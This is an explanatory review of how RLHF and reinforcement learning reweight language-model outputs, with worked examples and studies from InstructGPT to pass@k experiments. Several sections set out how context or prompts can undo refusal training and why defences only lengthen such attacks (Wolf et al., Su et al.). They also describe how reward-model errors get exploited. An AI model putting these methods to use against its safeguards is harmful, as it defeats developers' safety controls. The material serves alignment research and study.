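The cooking model from the introduction is an example of how the formula applies to a behaviour that developers want to suppress. Suppose that when a user asks for the capital of Australia, the starting model discloses it with probability 0.9 and refuses with probability 0.1. The reward is −1 for disclosing and +1 for refusing, and β is 0.25.

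The rewards differ by 2, and 2 divided by 0.25 is 8, so training divides the odds of disclosure by e^8, or about 2,981. The odds fall from 9 to 0.003, so the model now discloses the capital about 0.3% of the time. The next table shows why the optimal rate is not zero.

| How often the model discloses | Average reward | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (no change) | −0.8000 | 0.0000 | −0.8000 |
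| 0.3% (the optimum) | 0.9940 | 0.5689 | 0.4251 |
| 0.03% | 0.9994 | 0.5748 | 0.4246 |
| Never | 1.0000 | 0.5756 | 0.4244 |

Removing the last 0.3% would increase the penalty slightly more than the reward. The objective is also nearly equal across the last three rows, so training on it does very little to select one over another.

Now suppose the user first pastes in a half-finished quiz with ten other capitals filled in, and this raises the starting model's odds of disclosure over refusal from 9 to 9,000. If the rewards stay at −1 and +1, training still divides the odds by 2,981. That leaves them at about 3, so the model discloses the capital about 75% of the time. Suppression that looked almost complete fails here because the context changed the starting probabilities but not the rewards.

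| β | Odds of disclosure divided by | Disclosure, plain question | Disclosure, after the quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 55% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 14% | 99.4% |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 0.3% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 485 million | 0.000002% | 0.002% |

All the numbers in this example are invented, including the thousandfold change. A reward model that gave disclosure a score of −3 after the quiz would bring the probability of disclosure back down to about 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that training reaches the optimum for both prompts. A real model's training might never have included a pasted quiz, in which case the model would have to generalise from other prompts and could refuse more or less often than the formula predicts.

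### Arguments that some prompt will always work

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) turned a similar idea into a theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Their framework, "behavior expectation bounds", scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness, and measures a model by its expected score.

They then describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text. A badly behaved source has weight α, which may be tiny, and a well-behaved source has the rest. A prompt changes these weights by Bayes' rule. If the prompt is much more typical of the badly behaved source than of the well-behaved one, the model's continuation will probably come from the badly behaved source.

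The theorem also needs the two sources to remain distinguishable. On average, each further sentence drawn from the bad source must have a log-probability at least d higher under that source than under the good one. (Wolf and colleagues write this quantity as β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty.) There is then a prompt that brings the model's expected score to within ε of the bad source's level, or below it, with a length in sentences of

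(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / d.

For Llama models, they estimated that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and d between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) is 20 and d is 10, the bad source has a weight of about 1 in 485 million, but each sentence multiplies its odds by about 22,000, so two sentences make the sources equally likely. With ε set to 0.1, the formula gives 2.4 sentences. Making the bad source a million times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences.

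Common defences force an attacker to write a longer prompt but don't prevent the attack. If the developer puts a protective instruction before the user's message, the prompt length that guarantees success grows in proportion to the instruction's length. If the system generates n answers and shows the best, the attacker needs only log(n)/d more sentences, or 0.7 for a thousand answers when d is 10.

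The theorem's weak point is its assumption that one component of the model behaves badly after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest however long the text becomes. Any model's probabilities can be split mathematically into two components, but a model that behaved well after every prompt would have no component like this. The theorem therefore proves that models with such a component are vulnerable, but not that every aligned model has one.

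Wolf and colleagues could not extract such a component from a real model, so they used a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, fine-tuned to behave badly, as a stand-in. When they gave the original model prompts written by the copy, the two models' predictions converged after about three sentences, roughly in line with the theory. This supports the proposed mechanism in that model, but a fine-tuned copy is not evidence that the original contains a separate badly behaved component.

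In the same experiments, the estimated d was about five times higher for the RLHF model than for the pretrained one. Wolf and colleagues conjecture from this that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

Other objections concern how much the result matters in practice. The proof builds its prompt by sampling from the bad source. An attacker does not have that source, but the experiment suggests that an imitation can be good enough. A limit on prompt length could block the attack if α were small enough. The result for choosing among n answers assumes that the system must show one, so it does not cover a filter that can reject them all.

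In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They treat answers as long passages instead of single sentences. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous device, and a query, which is the wording around it. An attacker can change only the query, and can shift the model's answer probabilities only by a limited amount. Under these assumptions, an attack is more likely to succeed when the possible harmful answers greatly outnumber the safe ones.

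Their theorem also assumes that safety training leaves the harmful answers possible and that changing the query can move the model towards them. Its guarantee becomes empty if training concentrates models in an extremely safe region.

Su and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a starting model that still gives harmful answers. They propose computing the penalty for a harmful prompt against the starting model's answers to a safer version of that prompt. In the worked example, this would lower the starting odds of 9 that the reward has to overcome.

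### How closely real training follows the formula

Every fine-tuned model fits the formula for some reward, so a model that fits it is not evidence for the reweighting picture. That reward is β log(π/π₀), as Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) note in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, which uses the formula to combine models of different sizes. The formula makes a testable prediction only when researchers know the reward and penalty used in training.

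Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple tested such a prediction in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026). They sampled 10,000 answers per prompt from a starting model and calculated the highest average reward that any method could reach at each level of KL divergence. They did this for a 1-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to respond safely to harmful prompts.

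PPO, DPO and a related method called GRPO all fell well short of the limit at every level of divergence tested. They gained less reward than the optimum would have at the same distance from the starting model, so some of their changes to the model did not increase the reward. Best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit without changing any parameters. At the largest divergences it needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt, which is far too many for a product.

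The optimum is therefore better understood as an upper limit on the reward that a given amount of change can produce, and is a poor description of what RLHF does to a particular model.

Errors in the reward model widen the gap between the theory and what developers want. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the damage grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. Overrating an answer by 1 point multiplies its odds by 55 when β is 0.25, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The smaller β made the refusal in the worked example much harder to undo, but developers who weaken the penalty for that reason also make the model more likely to exploit mistakes in the reward.

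RLVR often departs further from the formula. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the penalty as optional in this kind of training. Without the penalty, if correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, all models that are always correct score equally, whether they produce one solution or a hundred. The details of training, rather than the objective, then determine which solutions survive.

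Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the starting model with the latest version of the trained one, which allows another round of reweighting. In the worked example, two complete rounds would divide the odds of disclosure by 2,981 twice, cutting the 75% after the quiz to about 0.1%.

Training can limit how far the model moves even without an explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that stopping training early has much the same effect as such a penalty, and that PPO also limits how far the model moves at each step.

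Wu and colleagues also showed that if training only reweights answers, multiplying the probability of every correct one by the same factor of at least 1, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts cannot fall for any k. Yet when the trained models in their tests were allowed many attempts, the problems they could no longer solve outnumbered the ones they could newly solve. Reinforcement learning had done something besides reweighting, and in this case it had made some correct solutions less likely.

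### What a model can reach within a budget

The rule that zero stays zero almost never applies. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every token a positive probability, so every finite text has a positive probability too, including proofs that nobody has yet found. Taken literally, the rule would therefore allow RLHF to teach a model almost anything.

Suppose a solution needs 20 steps in a row and the starting model has a 10% chance of getting each one right, so its chance of getting the whole solution right is 10^−20. With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and a β of 0.02, the formula predicts that the trained model will succeed 98% of the time. But training can reinforce only answers that the model produces, and the chance of even one success in a billion attempts is about 1 in 100 billion, so training would not reach that success rate.

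Sampling can't distinguish such a solution from one that is merely rare. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails 8,192 times in a row, researchers can be 95% confident only that its chance of success is below about 1 in 2,700.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, consider how small a probability is rather than whether it is zero. They compare the model with a source of good answers and measure how often that source gives an answer that the model is at least N times less likely to give. Suppose an expert would write a certain proof with probability 0.2 and the model with probability 0.0001. The model is 2,000 times less likely to write it, so with about 2,000 attempts it has nearly the same chance of producing the proof as the expert has with one.

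Best-of-N provably works well if and only if such large gaps are uncommon. Researchers understand the corresponding condition for reinforcement learning less well.

This result also implies that a model with a lower pretraining loss can be a worse starting point for fine-tuning. The loss is an average, whereas coverage depends on rare answers to which the model gives far too little probability. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, predictions kept improving on average while coverage sometimes got worse. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* uses a mathematical model of pretraining and fine-tuning to argue that varied, balanced pretraining data builds abilities that stay hidden until fine-tuning activates them. In that model, reinforcement learning keeps improving with more data as long as the tasks are not too hard.

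Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base a definition of ability on the same concern. Their "accessible support" is the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget for sampling, search and training. Fine-tuning elicits a capability if it makes a behaviour already in that set more reliable, and creates one if it adds a new behaviour to the set. They call this a "free-energy" perspective because the RLHF objective has the same form as free energy in physics, which balances energy against entropy.

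They distinguish four situations, shown here with invented examples.

| Position of the behaviour | Example | What fine-tuning does |
|---|---|---|
| Common in the starting model | It answers politely in most attempts | Elicits: makes the behaviour consistent |
| Rare but within the budget | It solves a problem once in 500 attempts | Elicits: makes a rare success common |
| Behind a barrier | It needs 20 unlikely steps in a row | Creates, if search, tools or rewards for single steps open a path |
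| Outside the model's reach | It needs a fact that was never in the training data | Cannot help without new information |

Developers can overcome the barrier in the 20-step solution by rewarding each correct step separately, so that training has something to reinforce from the beginning. Raising the chance of getting each step right from 10% to 90% would raise the chance of a complete solution from 10^−20 to 12%.

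Under these definitions, knowing whether a model was trained with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning is not enough to tell whether the training created anything new. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a stronger model can give a model behaviours it would never have produced itself, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty may only make existing behaviours more frequent. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help create capabilities, but credit the search, feedback and tools that expose the model to new attempts.

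A drawback of their definition is that the answer depends on how many attempts the researcher allows. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts and training raises this to once in 100, a researcher who allows 1,000 attempts will probably conclude that training created the ability, while one who allows a million will conclude that the model already had it. Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support has no single correct estimate.

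The definition treats reweighting a model's outputs and expanding its reach as alternatives, but in this example reweighting alone brought the solution within reach of 1,000 attempts. Training could do this because it uses far more attempts than a typical test, so it can find and reinforce successes that the test would miss. A claim that fine-tuning created an ability is therefore incomplete unless it states how many attempts the starting model was given and which tools it had.

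## Experiments that vary model size and fine-tuning separately

Researchers can separate the effect of size from that of fine-tuning by taking models of several sizes, fine-tuning each in several ways and testing every combination. Few have done this in full, because large models are expensive to train. Many of the best-known experiments date from 2022 to 2024, when fine-tuning was a much smaller part of training than it is now.

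### InstructGPT and what people preferred

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) reports the most famous of these experiments. OpenAI tested GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, each as a base model, as a base model with a prompt that helped it follow instructions, after SFT, and after RLHF. For RLHF, all three sizes used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, so differences between them can't be due to a larger reward model.

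About 40 contractors judged the answers. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had the helpful prompt. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Fine-tuning the largest model took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining it.

"Preferred" here meant that a contractor thought one answer better served a request from a user of OpenAI's models. About 57% of the requests asked for open-ended writing or ideas. GPT-3 often failed at these because it didn't attempt the task, so its knowledge wasn't tested. When someone asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, but GPT-3 wrote several more requests for stories, much as a base model may answer a quiz question with another quiz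 question.

The contractors were not the customers. They had also produced the training data, but a second group who had produced none of it had similar preferences. The results were much the same on requests written for GPT-3 as on those written for earlier InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

The small model's win does not mean it was more capable. The next table gives scores on four standard tests in which the prompt included solved examples. "RLHF only" is the version OpenAI trained first, and InstructGPT is the improved version.

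| Test | GPT-3, 175B | RLHF only, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.9 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 27.7 |

The small model that people preferred to GPT-3 scored 11 to 23 points lower than GPT-3 on each of these tests. Fine-tuning therefore seems to matter more than a hundredfold increase in size if we look only at people's preferences, but less if we look only at test scores.

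The "RLHF only" column shows what OpenAI called the "alignment tax", a loss of ability on some tasks caused by RLHF. OpenAI recovered most of the lost ability by having the model keep predicting ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Strengthening the KL penalty did not repair the loss in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even at 100 times the usual strength, probably because the penalty acts only on the prompts used in RLHF, few of which resembled these tests.

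In the same data, size and fine-tuning do interact on TruthfulQA. The next table shows how often automatic classifiers judged each model's answers to be both true and informative.

| Version | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19.3% | 18.6% | 25.1% |
| SFT | 26.7% | 25.3% | 27.1% |
| RLHF only | 52.4% | 57.4% | 75.2% |
| InstructGPT | 28.5% | 46.4% | 68.9% |

On this test, the effect of size depends on the fine-tuning. Going from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters adds 6 points to the base model's score, almost nothing to the SFT model's, 23 points to that of the model with RLHF only, and 40 points to InstructGPT's.

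The prompt also affects how models answer. When models were instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the largest RLHF-only model gave true answers 88% of the time, but answers that were both true and informative only 38% of the time. The instructions made it less likely to answer without changing what it knew.

### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF. On multiple-choice questions from exams designed for people, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's performance on exams came mainly from pretraining.

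This is some of the cleanest evidence for the common summary, although the multiple-choice format helps the base model. The format makes clear what form the answer should take, so a base model's tendency to drift off topic has little effect on its score. On TruthfulQA, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF improved its score a great deal.

RLHF also worsened the model's calibration, which the exam scores don't measure. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% are right. The base model was well calibrated on a subset of MMLU, and the fine-tuned model was much less so.

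Accuracy can stay the same while calibration gets worse. Suppose a base model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70% on many questions and is right on 70% of them. If fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the favourite by 10, its probability rises to 96%. The model still chooses the same answers and is still right 70% of the time, but its probabilities are now misleading. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not establish that this was the cause.)

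GPT-4's exam scores were nearly the same before and after RLHF, but that result is a poor guide to methods developed after 2023. GPT-4o and o3 have similar pretraining losses, yet o3 is more capable, which suggests that reinforcement learning on reasoning raises test scores far more than RLHF did for GPT-4.

### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues asked what would happen if a model had the pretraining of a large model and the fine-tuning of a small one. Nobody can train such a model directly, but they estimated its probabilities from three existing models:

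log p(token) = log p(large base) + [log p(small tuned) − log p(small base)] + constant.

The part in brackets is what fine-tuning changed in the small model. The method adds this change to the large base model, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method follows from the reweighting formula in the theory of RLHF, which applies to whole answers, but approximates it by reweighting each token in turn.

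In the invented example below, a user asks for the capital of Australia, and only three tokens can come next. One of them, "What", would begin another quiz question.

| Next token | Small base | Small tuned | Change (tuned ÷ base) | Large base | Large base × change | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.30 | 0.960 | 83% |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.64 | 3.2 | 0.05 | 0.160 | 14% |
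| What | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.057 | 0.65 | 0.037 | 3% |

The table multiplies probabilities, which is the same as adding their logarithms. The small tuned model answers the question but will probably get it wrong. The large base model gives Canberra a much higher probability than Sydney, but will probably write another question instead of an answer. The combination gives the right answer because the small model's fine-tuning made both cities more likely by the same factor, so the large model's probabilities determine which city is more likely.

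Mitchell and colleagues call this "up-scaling". They also tested the reverse, "down-scaling", which adds the change from a large model's fine-tuning to a small base model. They used the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, with Vicuna as the fine-tuned version of Llama 1. The small models had 7 billion parameters and the large ones 33 to 180 billion. The prompts were 256 conversational requests from an Anthropic dataset and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

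GPT-4 judged the factual accuracy of each answer and, as a measure of helpfulness, estimated the chance that it would satisfy a critical user. Mitchell and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the small tuned model scored 0 and the large tuned model scored 1. Averaged over all families and both sets of prompts, up-scaling achieved nearly 70% of the possible gain in factuality and a smaller gain in helpfulness. Down-scaling mostly improved helpfulness.

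This is close to the common summary that facts come from the large base model and manner comes from fine-tuning. But that summary doesn't account for the second result, that fine-tuning a large model improves helpfulness more than fine-tuning a small one. What a model learns from fine-tuning seems to depend on its size.

The main weakness is GPT-4's reliability as a judge. Mitchell and colleagues had people check 100 answers, and they agreed with GPT-4 on whether an answer contained any factual error only 61% of the time. GPT-4 had found errors in about half of the answers, so random guesses would have matched its verdicts about half the time. The researchers then examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. If GPT-4 was also right whenever people agreed with it, its accuracy was about 91%, but that is a best case and depends on the 30 disagreements the researchers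 checked.

The two measures also overlap, since a critical user should be less satisfied with a false answer. The experiment is good evidence about factual accuracy in everyday answers, but weak evidence about reasoning, because neither set of prompts focused on mathematics or programming, which later fine-tuning has targeted heavily.

### How little fine-tuning is enough

The superficial alignment hypothesis also predicts that a little fine-tuning is enough, which the emulation experiment cannot support. For *LIMA*, researchers at Meta and three universities fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They chose 750 from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow, and wrote or adapted the other 250 in a consistent style.

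On 300 prompts, people rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The comparison with Alpaca is more informative because the models are the same size. The researchers fine-tuned another 65-billion-parameter Llama model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and people tended to prefer LIMA's answers. This is probably because LIMA's training examples had more varied prompts and better answers. In tests on a smaller model, both of these improved the results, while adding more examples alone did little.

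Fine-tuning was less effective at making LIMA's responses safe than at teaching it the format of a response. The 1,000 examples included 13 harmful or offensive requests with careful replies. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 in which the user had malicious intent.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared a fine-tuned model's choice of tokens with its base model's. They had the fine-tuned model answer 1,000 requests. For each token, they gave the base model the request and the preceding part of the answer, and checked how highly it ranked the fine-tuned model's choice. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens mostly expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Words that stated facts were usually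 the base model's first choice.

Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt with three example answers in the style of an assistant. With this prompt and no further training, strong base models matched or beat their fine-tuned versions, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

The percentages understate the effect of fine-tuning, because the base model was continuing an answer that the fine-tuned model had begun. If the two disagree on 22% of tokens, a base model writing alone would depart from that answer after four or five tokens, and probably sooner, since disagreements are most common at the start. One token can also determine the rest of the answer. For example, after "I cannot", a base model may complete the refusal as readily as a fine-tuned one.

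Raghavendra and colleagues ran the test on tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with solutions. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. The researchers then had GPT-4o choose the better answer to each problem, using the judging instructions from LIMA. It chose the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time.

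That result undermines much of the early evidence for the hypothesis. If a judge can overwhelmingly prefer the model that gets most of the problems wrong, a high preference score can't show that 1,000 examples brought out everything a model can do. Accuracy rose as a power law in the number of examples, and it rose faster in 70-billion-parameter models than in small ones.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that slow improvement does not show where an ability came from. Without help, the base models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the same kind of mathematics problems. A program with a compressed size of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. That is too little information to teach a model mathematics, so most of the ability must already have been in the base model. A program of 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and much larger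 programs did hardly any better.

The two findings are compatible because the hypothesis combines the claim that the ability comes from pretraining with the claim that a little fine-tuning brings all of it out. Raghavendra and colleagues have strong evidence against the second claim but little against the first.

In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (Interconnects, 2025), Lambert argues that fine-tuning brings out abilities latent in the base model, but that "superficial" is the wrong word because the work is extensive and the gains are large. Lambert compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the start of a season. The team can make the car much faster during the year without replacing either. Lambert's example is the small open model OLMoE, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions with nearly the same pretraining.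 The account is hard to refute, since someone can always say that a new skill was latent, and Lambert concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

Two studies from November 2026 also support only part of the hypothesis. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that, in a 1-billion-parameter model, a minimal amount of SFT taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. *Represented but misread* (2026) finds that the hypothesis holds for how models represent a text internally, but not for how they use that information to answer a question. Fine-tuning had changed weights in the early layers, and in some models less of the information reached the point where the answer begins, which a change to the format alone would not cause.

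### Fine-tuning as a source of facts

Fine-tuning a model to know facts is harder than fine-tuning it to adopt a style, because a model can't work out most facts for itself. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, using up to 150 million tokens. At the time, several groups reported that models trained with this cheap method nearly matched ChatGPT.

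The imitation models learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, exam questions and programming, the models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. More imitation data did not help, while a larger base model steadily did. In one answer about two reinforcement learning methods, the imitation model copied ChatGPT's layout of an overview, a list and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

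Gudibande and colleagues trained one version on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. This version did much better, and its accuracy on the test came close to ChatGPT's. The 6,000 answers are unlikely to have covered most of the facts in the test, so the training probably taught the model to give short factual answers from what it already knew. The experiment can't rule out that the model learned some of the facts.

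Raghavendra and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in 2024. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after the stated end of Llama 3's training data. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After they fine-tuned it on multi-step questions that contained nothing about these events, its score rose to 32%. The fine-tuning can't have supplied the missing news, so the model's guesses must have improved or its original training data must have included some of the news. Without this comparison, a researcher who fine-tuned the model on the news might have attributed all of the improvement to the new facts.

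The imitation study showed that people's ratings can rise a long way while accuracy stays flat, and LIMA's 14.7% result later confirmed this. The study's result on facts is narrower and applies to small models trained on a modest amount of data. Gudibande and colleagues thought that a far larger and more varied set of answers might close the gap.

### EvoLM: varying every stage

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller experiment that also varied the amount of pretraining text. They trained more than 100 models from scratch, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters, and varied every stage of training. They trained the models first on up to 320 billion tokens of educational web pages, then on up to 50 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text. Next they applied SFT and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, usually using 100,000 mathematics problems for each.

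The next table shows accuracy on mathematics tests for models that differ only in size and in the amount of general pretraining.

| Parameters | General pretraining tokens | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% |
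| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% |

With 80 billion pretraining tokens, quadrupling the parameters did not help. With 160 billion, it added 9 points after SFT and 10 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added 4 to 6 points in every row. In these models, the gain from size depended strongly on the amount of pretraining data and hardly at all on reinforcement learning. This differs from InstructGPT's TruthfulQA scores, where nearly all of the gain from size depended on the fine-tuning.

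The jump between 80 and 160 billion tokens deserves some caution, partly because the pattern depends on a handful of models. It is also surprising that a 4-billion-parameter model does no better than a 1-billion-parameter one, because the scaling formulas predict a lower loss for a larger model trained on the same text.

Training on mathematical text made a larger difference than any later stage. Qi and colleagues gave two 1-billion-parameter models the same SFT and tested them on school mathematics. The model trained without the mathematical text solved 6% of the problems, and the one trained on 42 billion tokens of it, mixed with 8 billion tokens of general text, solved 21%. Without the mathematical text, reinforcement learning sometimes gave worse results than SFT alone. This strongly supports the first half of the common summary, because 100,000 worked examples could not make up for mathematics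 missing from the model's pretraining.

Models trained only on mathematics, without the 8 billion tokens of general text, lost some of their general ability and also solved slightly fewer of the mathematics problems, at 19%. Mixing in some of the earlier training text, which was InstructGPT's remedy for the alignment tax, thus seems to reduce forgetting at other stages of training too.

More SFT kept improving mathematics scores up to 400,000 examples, 40 times the largest number that Raghavendra and colleagues had used. The improvement did not carry over reliably to code, logic and common-sense questions. When Qi and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100,000 examples, scores on the other subjects peaked after two to four passes and then fell, while mathematics scores kept improving until about the eighth pass. Reinforcement learning also added less after heavy SFT.

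These models are very small by current standards, and the strongest solved barely a quarter of the mathematics problems in one attempt. A method that adds 5 points to a weak model may do much more for one that already solves some hard problems. Even so, Qi and colleagues saw a pattern that bears on larger models. As reinforcement learning continued past four passes through the data, a model's share of correct answers kept rising on problems it could already solve, but it solved fewer problems at least once in 16 attempts.

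## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

In the EvoLM experiments, long reinforcement learning made small models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but reduced the number of problems they solved at least once in 16 attempts. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about how general this pattern is. If reinforcement learning only turns occasional successes into frequent ones, the common summary holds even for mathematics and programming, which developers now target heavily with fine-tuning. The summary is wrong about those subjects if reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model could not solve in any realistic number of attempts.

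### Why researchers count many attempts

A model's score from single attempts would rise whether reinforcement learning added new abilities or made existing ones more reliable, so researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

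Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each with probability 0.02. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first problem with probability 0.9 and never solves the second.

| Attempts (k) | Base model's pass@k | Tuned model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The tuned model is far better for a user who asks once. With 35 or more attempts, the base model does better because it still has some chance of solving the second problem. In this invented example, training made the model reliably solve a problem it had rarely solved before, but it also made the model stop solving the second problem and gave it no new abilities.

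Running only k attempts gives a noisy estimate of pass@k, so researchers usually generate a larger number n and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one correct attempt, which is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 256 attempts are correct, pass@128 is 75%, whereas a single batch of 128 attempts would have given either 0% or 100%.

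### Base models that overtake their tuned versions

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The study used several mathematics tests to compare base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions tuned by reinforcement learning. The tuned models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its tuned version when both had 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming tasks and problems with images, although the starting models there had already had some fine-tuning.

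They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss at 256 attempts is small at first, about seven problems after 150 steps, and three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared finished slightly above the base model on this test. The results are therefore better evidence that training failed to widen the range of problems the model can solve than that it always narrows that range. There was also much room for ordinary improvement, since the base model could solve 69% of the problems occasionally, while the most heavily trained version solved only 28% reliably.

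Results on individual problems show the same pattern. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The tuned version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the tuned model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored well above its base model however many attempts both had. Any limit Yue and colleagues found therefore applies to reinforcement learning, not to fine-tuning in general. They suggest that the space of possible texts is too large to explore by trial and error, so a model mostly tries what pretraining has made likely, and training then reinforces the attempts that succeed. Although a KL penalty is meant to keep a model close to where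 it started, adding one left the single-attempt score about the same and considerably lowered pass@128.

### Lucky guesses and newly solved problems

A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and over many attempts it may guess the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program choosing at random has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, a tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

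They also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve a model's reasoning even when the reasoning itself is never checked. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 20% of the time, and half of a model's attempts reason soundly. The average reward is then 0.55. Sound attempts earn 0.35 more than that on average and faulty ones 0.35 less, so training makes sound reasoning more common. This explains why a model reasons well more often after training, which Yue and colleagues would accept, but it gives no reason to think the model could not reason soundly before.

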